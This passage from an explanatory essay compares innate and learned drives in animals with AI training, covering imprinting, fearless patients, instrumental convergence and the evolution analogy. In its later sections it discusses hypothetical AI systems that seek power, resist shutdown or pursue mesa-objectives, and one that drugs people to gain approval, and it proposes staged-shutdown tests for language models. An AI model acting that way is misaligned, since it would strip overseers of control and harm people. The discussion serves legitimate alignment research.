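A piece of cloth could partly satisfy the mice because the circuit responds to touch and needs no concept of a mouse. But people seem to care about things that no sense organ detects, such as fairness, reputation and the welfare of a distant relative. A child has to learn these concepts, so how could genes specify a reward for them?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that genes mostly can't tie drives directly to learned concepts. A person's concept of death, for example, is a pattern of connections among neurons in the cortex. Learning creates the pattern, and the neurons involved probably differ from person to person. Genes direct the building of the brain before this learning takes place. They can't connect the neurons that will represent death to a fear circuit, because nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be. Turner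 calls such concepts inaccessible to the genome.

By the same reasoning, genes cannot directly reward the thought of helping one's family or punish the thought of cheating on a partner. But they can reward signals that arrive at a predictable place. Signals from the eye, for example, travel along fibres that are in much the same position in everyone, so genes could build a rough detector for baby faces and connect it to reward. Turner concludes that hardwired motivation must be fairly simple, and that most human values arise when learning builds on it.

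Even if most people's concepts form in roughly the same places, Turner doubts that genes could find them by targeting a region. People blind from birth develop a very different cortical layout yet also care about other people, and a circuit wired to the usual region would miss the relevant concepts in their brains. Turner did not rule out a cleverer mechanism, and at different times estimated a 3% to 8% chance that genes reach several such mental events.

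The argument is weaker for goals that concern the state of the body. Animals regulated their energy and temperature long before any of them had a large cortex, and the signals involved, such as hormones in the blood, still arrive at known places. Genes can therefore connect newer learning machinery to these old regulators without specifying where the brain represents the concept of food.

Curiosity may be easy to specify for a related reason. A brain that learns by prediction has to compute its own errors, and it can do so in a predictable place whatever the prediction is about. A rule that rewards surprise, or a reduction in error, needs no list of interesting things, but it also doesn't direct curiosity toward anything in particular. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out that a purely curious mind might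 spend its life finding patterns in clouds. He thinks human infants avoid this partly because the brainstem draws their attention to faces and speech.

### How a crude signal can train a fine one

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, over 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes wire it to produce innate reactions and to send the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

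Each part needs its own sensory processing. For a mouse, a dark shape that expands overhead often means a diving bird, and the mouse has to run the first time it sees one. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise the shape, but genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so. So the steering subsystem uses a cruder visual area in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, which detects a few such things from birth.

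This explains fear of birds but not shame at a mistake in front of a colleague, since the brainstem has no innate way to detect a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one innate signal, such as the signal for flinching or laughing, from activity in the cortex. Learning strengthens the connections from neurons that improve the prediction and weakens the others. The innate circuit then responds to the prediction, which lets it react to learned concepts that it cannot detect directly.

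Adam Marblestone gives laughter as one example in the magazine Asterisk. In his account, a baby laughs when an innate circuit registers slight danger together with general safety, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor learns which situations trigger this reaction. Its inputs become more abstract as the child's concepts do, until a mild social threat in a joke can also make the child laugh.

Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details, and nobody has identified a Thought Assessor for shame. But parts of the idea work in other cases. In a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, an innate detector registered only that one object had made another move. The model labelled the likely mover a "hand", then learned which way a face was looking by using the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands. In a biological case, young songbirds memorise an older bird's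 song, and their dopamine neurons then respond according to whether each practice note comes closer to the memory. The bird's brain thus rewards a match with a song that its genes do not contain.

### A chick and its hen

Chicks can walk soon after hatching and need to stay near their mother, but their genes cannot specify what she looks like. Instead, during a short period early in life, the chick learns what to follow, a process called imprinting. Young geese imprinted on the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and followed him.

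In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave chicks raised in darkness a choice between a stuffed hen and a red box. Chicks that had first received some general stimulation came to prefer the hen, although they had never seen either object. A stuffed animal of another species attracted them about as well, and so did a hen with its body parts jumbled, as long as the head and neck were intact. The researchers also damaged a small area of the forebrain in some chicks. These chicks no longer preferred an object they had learned to follow, but still preferred things that looked roughly like a hen. The preference for hen-like things and the learned preference therefore depend on different parts of the brain.

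We can use Byrnes's scheme to see how the first could train the second. Suppose an innate signal is 1 when the detector registers a head and neck and 0 otherwise. A predictor receives inputs from two learned patterns, one active when the chick sees this particular hen and the other when it sees straw. Its prediction is the sum of the weights of the active inputs, and after each moment it adds half the error to each of those weights.

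| In view | Innate signal | Prediction | New weight for the hen | New weight for straw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen and straw | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straw | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hen and straw | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Straw | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Hen and straw | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Straw | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| After many such moments | | | 1 | 0 |

The predictor learns to respond to this hen, even when she faces away and her head is hidden, and to ignore straw. It would work equally well wherever in the brain the pattern for the hen formed. Real chicks may learn by a different rule, perhaps by mere exposure. Either way, the learning has to slow down or stop after a while. Otherwise the next hen to walk past would begin to replace the first.

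A rough detector is enough because the first large moving thing a wild chick sees is nearly always its mother. Otherwise, the chick can imprint on a box or a person. Chicks imprint even on objects that never feed them, so food does not explain the attachment. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese showed in 1969 that newly hatched chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal just to switch on a flashing light, a conspicuous object of the kind they imprint on. The chick's attachment to one hen is among the clearest examples of an acquired drive.

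Imprinting shows that genes can make an animal value something even when they cannot encode a description of it, if a simple cue reliably accompanies it at the right age. It's much less clear what the cue for fairness would be.

### What heritability can show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner's view gives genes too small a role. People's values are partly heritable. Miller argues that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, genetic influence should shrink as people grow up, but the heritability of behavioural traits tends to increase with age. He adds that brain scans of relatives show genetic influence throughout the cortex as well as in the older regions beneath it.

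Heritability is a ratio:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait among people in a population is associated with genetic variation, by whatever route. Suppose differences in a pain-receptor gene make peppers burn some people's mouths more than others', and this accounts for most of the variation in how much people like a certain curry. Liking the curry would then be highly heritable, although no gene specifies a liking for curry.

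The increase in heritability with age also fits this picture. At ten, people eat what their parents cook. If genetic differences contribute 1 unit of variance in taste at that age and experience contributes 3, heritability is 1/4. By forty, people have tried many foods and kept the ones that suited them. If genetic differences now contribute 3 units and experience contributes 1, heritability is 3/4. Byrnes explains values in this way, arguing that people with similar innate rewards gradually arrive at similar lives. He also accepts that genes determine the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which biases what each area learns without supplying the content.

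Miller also objects, more generally, that genes never need to "scan" a finished trait to build it. Variants that build a slightly better spine spread, and Miller argues that the same should hold for values. This is right about how selection works, but a spine grows in a predictable place, whereas a learned concept does not. Turner's claim is about which mechanisms selection can improve. Heritability is compatible with both direct and indirect mechanisms, so it neither refutes nor supports Turner's argument.

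### Is status an innate goal?

People in every society seem to care about their standing, which makes status an obvious candidate for an innate goal. Byrnes doubts that it can be one. Whether one person outranks another depends on a web of learned facts about who admires whom and for what, and he thinks that no genetic mechanism could pick out exactly that. (His own introduction uses a reward for high status as an example, but labels it an oversimplification.)

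He suggests a less specific drive that makes it rewarding when another person has good feelings about you. This drive would lead people to seek status, claim credit, avoid blame and follow social norms. It could also lead to pride, as people learn to imagine approval. This would help explain why some people defend a principle even when they expect everyone around them to scorn them for it, which would be strange if they were seeking status.

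The proposal explains more than a simple status drive does, but no experiment has yet distinguished between them. It may also fit humans better than other animals. Rank among hens or mice depends largely on who gives way to whom, and a crude detector could register a rival's retreat. Chen and Macosko, neuroscientists who have adopted Byrnes's division of the brain, cite evidence that dominance changes the balance of innate drives. Some signal of rank must therefore reach the circuits behind those drives, although this does not show that animals seek rank for its own sake.

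### Counting cell types

If Byrnes is right, the steering subsystem needs many special-purpose circuits, while the learning subsystem can repeat a few designs on a large scale. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that the cells of the mouse brain show this pattern.

Their evidence comes from existing atlases, which sort neurons into types by which genes are active in them. Chen and Macosko compare the number of types in each region with the number of neurons. The greatest variety is in the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko describe each relationship as a power law:

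number of types = k × (number of neurons)ᵇ

In the learning regions b is below 1, and in the steering regions it is above 1. With invented values of 0.3 and 1.2, ten times as many neurons would mean twice as many types in a learning region and sixteen times as many in a steering region.

Chen and Macosko infer from these counts that the variety exists to encode innate drives and reflexes, so that these regions work as the animal's reward function. But much of the variety could serve other purposes. The brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, which they say takes elaborate circuitry, and the counts don't show how many of the types are involved in reward. The thalamus is among the most varied regions but is not on their list of steering structures. Since the counts compare regions of one species' brain, they also don't directly show how either subsystem grew during evolution.

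The paper is also not an independent test of Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the division they use to group the regions. His theory predicts the pattern, but the pattern would also fit a brainstem with many specialised reflexes and only a few rewards. Experiments that stimulate one type of cell at a time provide more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite such experiments in rodents on thirst, itch, nausea and the need for air, and the experiments on isolation neurons are evidence of the same kind.

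## Whether self-preservation and power-seeking are drives of their own

Hunger, thirst and the urge to flee a swooping bird all help keep an animal alive. They may stem from a more general wish to go on living. Or evolution may have built many separate defences, each against one kind of danger, without making the animal care about survival itself. Power raises a similar question, because an animal that fights for rank might want rank itself or only the food and mates that come with it.

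We can test whether self-preservation is a drive of its own by studying people who have lost one defence against harm. If they also have a general wish to survive, it should make up for the loss whenever they can see the danger coming.

### Living without pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They had inherited a fault in a gene that pain-sensing neurons need. They could feel touch and tickling, and their intelligence was normal. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost a third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections that doctors recognised only later, when the child limped or stopped using a limb.

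The older children knew what should hurt, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles. The researchers had begun with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house.

These children seem to have understood danger without caring about it, but people also rely on pain to notice injuries. Someone who can't feel a burn may not know their skin is burning, however much they want to live. Toddlers bite their tongues before they understand injury, and some boys who feel pain normally also jump off roofs.

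Adults with such conditions do protect themselves, though it takes effort. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults with a different genetic form, all of whom had lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor injuries became infected, and advises daily checks of the hands, feet and joints. In *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010), a girl who had bitten her fingers without distress as a baby had stopped by the age of five, after adults taught her and reasoned with her. Understanding can therefore partly replace pain, so people must have some other reason to look after their bodies. But without pain to interrupt what they are doing, they have to stay constantly attentive.

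Pain and fear may be partly linked defences. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman who often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh. She also reported never panicking, even in a recent road accident. She had inherited two genetic changes that slow the breakdown of anandamide, a chemical that affects both pain and anxiety.

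### Fear of snakes and fear of suffocation

A patient known as SM provides a better test because she can see a danger and describe it. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain that helps trigger responses to threats. For years she had told researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) reports that when researchers took her to a pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite. The researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She said she was overcome with curiosity, and she never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

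SM had behaved similarly with a large snake outdoors, so her behavior may not have depended on trusting the staff to keep her safe. Attackers had also threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she remembered feeling angry and upset but not afraid. Knowing that something could harm her did little to keep her away from it.

Justin Feinstein's team later asked SM, two other patients with the same disease and 12 healthy volunteers to breathe 35% carbon dioxide. Excess carbon dioxide is a sign of suffocation. According to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013), the three patients felt more fear and panic than the volunteers, and all three said they had been scared of suffocating and dying. It was the first fear SM had felt since childhood. Nature reports that this surprised the researchers, but their 2011 paper had suggested that the brainstem would trigger fear of dangers inside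 the body.

In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) retested the other two patients, identical twins, with a drug that acts like adrenaline. Both became anxious and one had a panic attack. The other twin reported no breathlessness, whereas every healthy volunteer felt some.

So a person can be terrified of dying from one cause and approach another with interest. Only a handful of people have this kind of brain damage, and it would help to find people with the opposite pattern, who fear outside threats but not suffocation. People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome come close, since many feel no air hunger when carbon dioxide builds up, but their fear of outside threats has been studied less.

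### Survival circuits

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux uses the term "defensive survival circuits" for the brain systems that detect and respond to threats. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) points out that every organism has to obtain energy, regulate its fluids, avoid harm and reproduce. How it does so depends on its body, so some mammals flee by running and others by swimming or flying. Even bacteria, which have no neurons with which to represent death, move away from harmful chemicals.

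On this account, information about a threat takes two routes through the human brain. One goes through the amygdala and triggers freezing, flight and a racing heart. The other goes to the cortex, which combines the information with memories and beliefs to produce the conscious feeling of fear.

The second part is controversial. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that decades of work by Jaak Panksepp found similar emotional circuits in all mammals, and that these circuits give an emotion its tone before any elaborate thought. The dispute is mainly about what animals feel. Panksepp described several distinct circuits, so neither view requires a single drive to survive.

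LeDoux's account suggests how a more general wish to live could arise. People fear a medical diagnosis or political instability, which no innate detector could recognise. Someone who has learned what death is can see a snake bite and a lump under the skin as the same threat. If Turner is right that genes cannot directly access the concept of death, people learn the general wish to live, building on inherited defences.

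### Animals that die for reproduction

Selection favours survival only as far as it helps an animal's genes spread. While mating, a male Australian redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs. According to *Functional morphology of immature mating in a widow spider*, females attack only males that adopt this position. If the female eats the male, he mates for longer and she is less likely to mate again, so he fathers a larger share of her young.

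He gives up little by dying. *Coy Males and Seductive Females in the Sexually Cannibalistic Colonial Spider* cites evidence that 80% of redback males die before finding even one mate. If being eaten raises a male's share of the eggs from 45% to 90% (invented figures), the somersault gains him 45% of a brood. Surviving would give him at best about a 20% chance of finding another female and fertilising 45% of her eggs, which averages out to 9% of a brood.

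The behaviour is also conditional. Redback males sometimes mate with females that have not yet had their final moult, and *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* notes that they do not somersault when they do. Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, also describe a constriction that forms in the male's abdomen and keeps him from dying too early. The katipo, a closely related species, has neither the somersault nor the constriction. If the genetic basis is as simple as their crosses between the two species suggest, selection could produce the sacrifice without rebuilding the male's whole motivation.

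Honeybees die for their relatives. A worker's barbed sting lodges in a mammal's skin and tears out of her body as she pulls away. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Workers rarely reproduce while their queen is alive, so c is close to zero. A worker can often sting another insect and survive, so she may simply be attacking an intruder, without anything in her brain weighing up her own death.

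Male antechinuses, mouse-sized Australian marsupials, die within weeks of their first breeding season. Stress hormones surge while they compete for mates, and their immune systems collapse. Males castrated beforehand survive. Diana Fisher and colleagues argued in 2013 that females of such species breed in a short, synchronised season, timed so that food will be plentiful for their young, and that this favours males that put all their effort into mating then.

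These cases show that selection readily favors traits that lead to an animal's death, but they are weaker evidence about what the animals want. A male antechinus does not seek death, and in his last week he may still run from an owl. Even the redback could have a general drive to survive that a stronger drive to mate overrides, just as a parent who gives food to a child may still be hungry. SM's case is stronger evidence against a single drive to survive, because no stronger drive required her to touch a tarantula.

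### Rank and the way a species lives

In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. They attributed the human drive to our evolution as a social species. If they are right, the drive should depend on how a species lives.

Squirrel monkeys fit this prediction. In 1991 Carol Mitchell, Sue Boinski and Carel van Schaik compared a species in Peru with one in Costa Rica. The females in Peru fed at fruit patches worth fighting over, and they formed a hierarchy. In Costa Rica the patches were so small that females rarely fought over food, and the researchers found no female hierarchy. Both species live in groups, so group living alone does not make females compete for rank. Likewise, in the simulated ocean described earlier, agents evolved to attack less when attacks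 did less damage.

Solitary animals compete too, but usually over space. Golden hamsters live one to a burrow, and two strangers in a cage will fight until one gives way. In the wild the loser can leave, so the winner keeps a territory rather than gaining a subordinate. A species can still have something like rank without living in stable groups. Adult male orangutans mostly travel alone, but those with large cheek pads drive one another away. Some other males go for years without developing pads, possibly because a dominant male lives nearby.

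Whether an animal seeks dominance also depends on opportunity. In 2005, Sabrina Burmeister, Erich Jarvis and Russell Fernald removed the dominant male from groups of an African cichlid fish. Within minutes, a subordinate male took on bright colours and began to behave like a dominant one.

The best-known experiments on rank circuits use mice that meet head-on in a narrow tube, where one has to back out. In 2017 Tingting Zhou, Hailan Hu and colleagues stimulated neurons in the frontal cortex of low-ranking mice, and the mice immediately began to push harder and defeat higher-ranking opponents. Mice that won at least six times in this way tended to keep their new rank without further stimulation. These neurons affect how hard a mouse competes, but the experiment does not show that mice find high rank rewarding.

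Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues came closer to showing a reward in 2016. Some of their male mice learned to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack a weaker male, even though they got no food or mate, so attacking was apparently reinforcing in itself. But a mouse could enjoy attacking without caring about rank, and Byrnes's doubts about whether genes can specify status as a goal would still apply. The evidence points to several competitive tendencies that ecology strengthens or weakens, with little support for a general drive for power.

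### Useful for almost any goal

Another explanation is that an agent needs no special drive to protect itself or gain power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to do both. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win after someone switches it off. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but in the sense used here they are instrumental goals, because the robot would let someone switch it off if that won the game. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis, the general claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have reasons to pursue the same means.

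*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this claim. Suppose an agent can go left, which switches it off permanently, or right, which leads to two rooms. It can stay in either room forever, and it maximizes only its long-run average reward. It has three possible endings, and rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to them in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of these, and in the other four the best policy is to stay on. With 99 rooms instead of two, being off is best in only one assignment in a hundred.

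The theorem covers much more complicated worlds. For any reward function, the same rewards can be reassigned to different states in many ways. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, then, under some further conditions, at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's score.

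Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × 𝔼[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of state s if the agent acts optimally. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being there, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

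An optimal agent does not always seek more power. In one of the paper's examples, one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, yet the lower-power route is better for two-thirds of reward functions. The higher-power route offers an extra outcome, but it is a detour for an agent rewarded for a different one.

The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent can observe all of it and acts optimally. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward. An agent that maximised only the reward at its next step would have no general reason to avoid shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result about power to policies that fall short of optimal by a limited amount, but real learners may fall much further short.

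"Most reward functions" also means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with every arrangement counting equally. But neither engineering nor natural selection produces rewards at random. The male redback spider is one of the exceptions, because the best outcome available to him is being eaten by the female. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that the theorem does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

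### Separating a drive from a means

The two explanations predict the same behaviour in most animals. An animal has to be alive to eat, mate or raise young, so it should run from a predator whether it has an innate fear or understands that death would end its other pursuits. The first explanation may depend on the second. Because escaping helps with so much else, selection can favour rewarding it directly, just as punishing thirst helped the simulated agents that could not eat while thirsty. Defences would then work through survival circuits that evolved because staying alive is useful for other goals.

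An animal's first encounter with a danger can show whether a particular defence is a drive of its own or a means to another goal. A mouse that runs from the first dark shape it sees expanding overhead has not worked out that it must stay alive to keep eating. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt tested food storing in a similar way. He raised squirrels on liquid food in cages without soil and then gave them nuts. After eating some, they scratched at the bare floor and tried to bury the rest. They had never lived through a winter shortage, and the floor could not hide a nut, so they were not carrying out a sensible plan to store food. But their urge was limited to nuts and similar objects, so it does not suggest a desire for resources in general.

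To find a general drive, researchers would have to test whether an agent still protects itself when doing so serves none of its other goals. They can't arrange this for a mouse, which will be hungry again tomorrow. Artificial agents are easier to test, including language models facing a staged shutdown, because the experimenter can decide when the task is complete. The explanations then make different predictions:

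| Situation | If survival is only a means | If the agent also has a survival drive |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would leave the task unfinished | Avoids shutdown | Avoids shutdown |
| The task will succeed either way | Makes no effort to avoid it | Avoids shutdown |
| Shutdown is what completes the task | Accepts shutdown | Resists, unless the task matters more |

A similar test for power-seeking would be to give the agent more resources than its task could use and check whether it still worked to get more.

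The agent would have to understand that its task no longer depended on it, or it might resist shutdown by mistake. It might also resist in order to pursue other goals the experimenter did not know about. And if training had often rewarded it for avoiding an off switch, it might keep doing so from habit, like the overtrained mice that kept pressing a lever for a drink they no longer wanted. Researchers should therefore use threats the agent had never met, such as a failing battery or the deletion of its program. An agent that resisted only the off switch would have one narrow defence, much as SM feared suffocation but not snakes. If the agent found new ways to escape each threat, with no task left to finish, a general drive to survive would be the better explanation.

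## How gradient training differs from evolution

Tests like these can show what an existing AI agent wants. To predict what future agents will want, some researchers appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that raised fitness, yet it produced people who use contraception and drink sugar-free cola. They conclude that training an AI system on a score won't necessarily produce a system that wants a high score, or one that wants what its designers were using the score to measure.

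### The argument in steps

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument a general form. They separate the objective that training uses to pick a network, O_base, from any objective that the network itself uses to pick its actions, O_mesa. If the network plans perfectly towards its own objective, training selects its parameters θ as follows:

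θ* = arg max over θ of 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward has the same form, with fitness in place of O_base.

Training scores networks only on their behaviour, so it cannot separate two objectives that lead to the same behaviour. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same score throughout training. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

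Evolutionary mismatch occurs when an inherited mechanism operates in conditions unlike those in which it evolved. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, including one male that kept trying while ants bit him. The bottles' shiny brown glass resembled a very large female.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat human mismatches as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of sucralose, which people invented to satisfy their inherited taste for sweetness although it supplies no energy. Similarly, an AI system that learned to win people's approval might, if it gained more power, drug them to make them express happiness.

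The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised fitness, over a very long time.
2. The people it produced want food, sex and company rather than fitness, and they now satisfy some of these wants in ways that leave them with fewer children.
3. Gradient training also favours whatever scores well, regardless of which goals produce the behaviour.
4. So training on a score need not produce a system that wants the score, and the difference may stay hidden until the system has options it lacked in training.

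Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion, that developers will almost certainly fail to give AI systems drives that remain compatible with human well-being. Human evolution supports step 4 fairly well because a single example can show that something is possible, but it isn't enough to show that the same thing nearly always happens. Whether it would nearly always happen in AI training depends on how closely training resembles selection, and Hubinger and colleagues do not expect their own analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

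*The Evolution Argument Sucks* correctly objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but the four steps only require a measure by which selection sorts organisms, and fitness is one.

### A species or a single life

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepts that people do not want fitness but thinks this tells us very little about AI training. Selection adjusted the reward circuits and learning rules from which people's values develop, not the values directly. If we already know a person's reward circuits, learning rules and surroundings, knowing how selection produced the circuits and rules does not help us predict that person's values. Gradient training adjusts the network that acts, so Pope compares it with learning within a lifetime.

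He also denies that contraception shows what happens when a system leaves its training environment. The brains of people who use contraception learned from birth in a modern society, so prehistoric and modern people are more like two separate training runs of the same learning system. Selection also needs differences to act on, and our distant ancestors could not have differed in how much they valued genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept.

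The point about separate training runs applies better to what people learn than to what they inherit. A child raised on ice cream likes sugar because of taste circuits that evolved long before ice cream existed. The world changed while the reward function stayed the same. Engineers could cause a similar failure by writing a reward for one setting and using it in another, although the fault would then lie in their reward, not in a goal the network had learned on its own.

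Pope's comparison also supports the modest conclusion in step 4. He points out that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward if it also killed someone they loved. Learning from reward has therefore produced creatures that want things other than reward. Pope finds this encouraging, because what people come to want is usually closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, is unlikely to want a world without them. But this is reassuring only if the rewarding experiences were the right ones, since a chick that imprints on a box has also learned what to want from its early experience.

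Steven Byrnes makes a related case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth). He thinks the analogy requires three things: an automatic search finds an algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the resulting algorithm is intelligent without the search still running. Byrnes doubts that engineers will build human-level AI in a way that meets all three. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines for generations. People also invented the standard learning algorithms. Byrnes prefers to compare evolution with the engineers, the genome with the code they write, a person's life with a training run, and an adult with a trained network.

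Yudkowsky and Soares reject this substitution in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on their book's website. They think developers act more like natural selection than like engineers designing a machine from first principles. Developers write the training code but do not design the resulting impulses, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to be messy and shallow, like a squirrel's.

Developments since Byrnes wrote have also made his conditions harder to apply. He acknowledged that GPT-3, then a leading language model, does a sort of learning between its layers that no programmer wrote, but he did not think this sort would be enough for AGI. Language models now reason at length with fixed weights, and gradient training has produced the learning rule Disco103, though people still write most of the surrounding code. Byrnes also expects controlling an AI system's goals to be very difficult whichever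 comparison is right, so his objection is not a reason to think AI is safe.

### Humans have multiplied

Another reply is that humans have done extremely well by evolution's measure. A few million people lived before farming began, and more than eight billion live now. If drives for food and sex led to that growth, perhaps a mismatch between an AI system's goals and its score need not do much harm either.

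But population growth shows only that people's drives led to reproduction, not that people wanted to reproduce as much as possible. Much of the recent growth came from falling death rates. Women had about five children on average in the 1950s and now have a little over two. The average is below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population steady, in more than half of countries. The argument from evolution is about what happens once people can satisfy a drive without its usual consequence, and reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations.

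Selection may eventually correct this mismatch. Suppose one person in ten strongly wants children and has three per couple, while everyone else has 1.5. If children always take after their parents, the first group doubles relative to the second every generation, and the ratio between them goes from 1:9 to 16:9 after four generations. A population can recover this way if it survives long enough. Developers can likewise retrain an AI system after a failure, but only if the failure leaves them able to.

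*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers, who choose what to train for, to breeders, who choose which animals to breed. Breeding seems closer to training than natural selection does, but it can also create drives that nobody selected for. Breeders selected broiler chickens for fast growth and got birds with enormous appetites. Farmers have to ration the food of the parent flocks, which otherwise become obese and less fertile.

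### Comparing the processes

The comparison changes from one feature to the next:

| | Evolution | Learning in one life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Connections in one brain | The network's weights |
| Main feedback | Offspring left over a whole life | Rewards and prediction errors | Errors on each word, then scores for answers or whole tasks |
| What the process starts from | The ancestors' genomes | Innate circuits | Random weights, then human text |
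| What survives the learner | Genes, and culture in some species | Whatever others learn from it | Weights, data and code |
| Who can intervene | Nobody, except in breeding | Parents and teachers, to some extent | Developers, at any stage |

The amount of information that evolution can pass on is small compared with what a brain contains. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can be one of four letters, so it holds 2 bits:

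3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes

An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 100 trillion bits, nearly 17,000 times as many as the genome holds. Genes therefore cannot set most synapses individually. Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an "information funnel" and note that gradient training has none, because it sets the weights directly.

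Even with this arithmetic, genes can have a large influence over motives. A short set of genetic instructions can produce a large, regular structure, and a small group of cells such as the AgRP neurons can determine whether an animal eats. But the genome is too small to specify everything the brain will learn, including where each concept will form.

Gradient training does not have that problem. If a network has a concept of honesty, training can strengthen the concept's effect on behaviour wherever it is in the network, because the gradient is calculated for every weight. But training may strengthen the wrong concept. In the mazes with red doors, it can adjust the weights for "door" and "red" equally well, and the score is the same whichever one the network follows.

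The processes also differ in how much learning they keep. Pope supposes that a brain changes twice a second for 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion changes

Selection shifts a population's genes slightly each generation, and most of what each animal learned is lost when it dies. Human culture preserves a small part of what people learn. Pope calculates that if it preserved only one ten-thousandth, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Training a network involves no comparable loss, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

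Feedback in evolution is coarse because thousands of a bird's choices contribute to one number, how many of its chicks survive. Sexual reproduction makes the feedback less coarse, because a gene appears in many different combinations and selection acts on its average effect. Language models receive much finer feedback during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict human text. A passage of 1,000 words gives them at least 1,000 separate errors to learn from.

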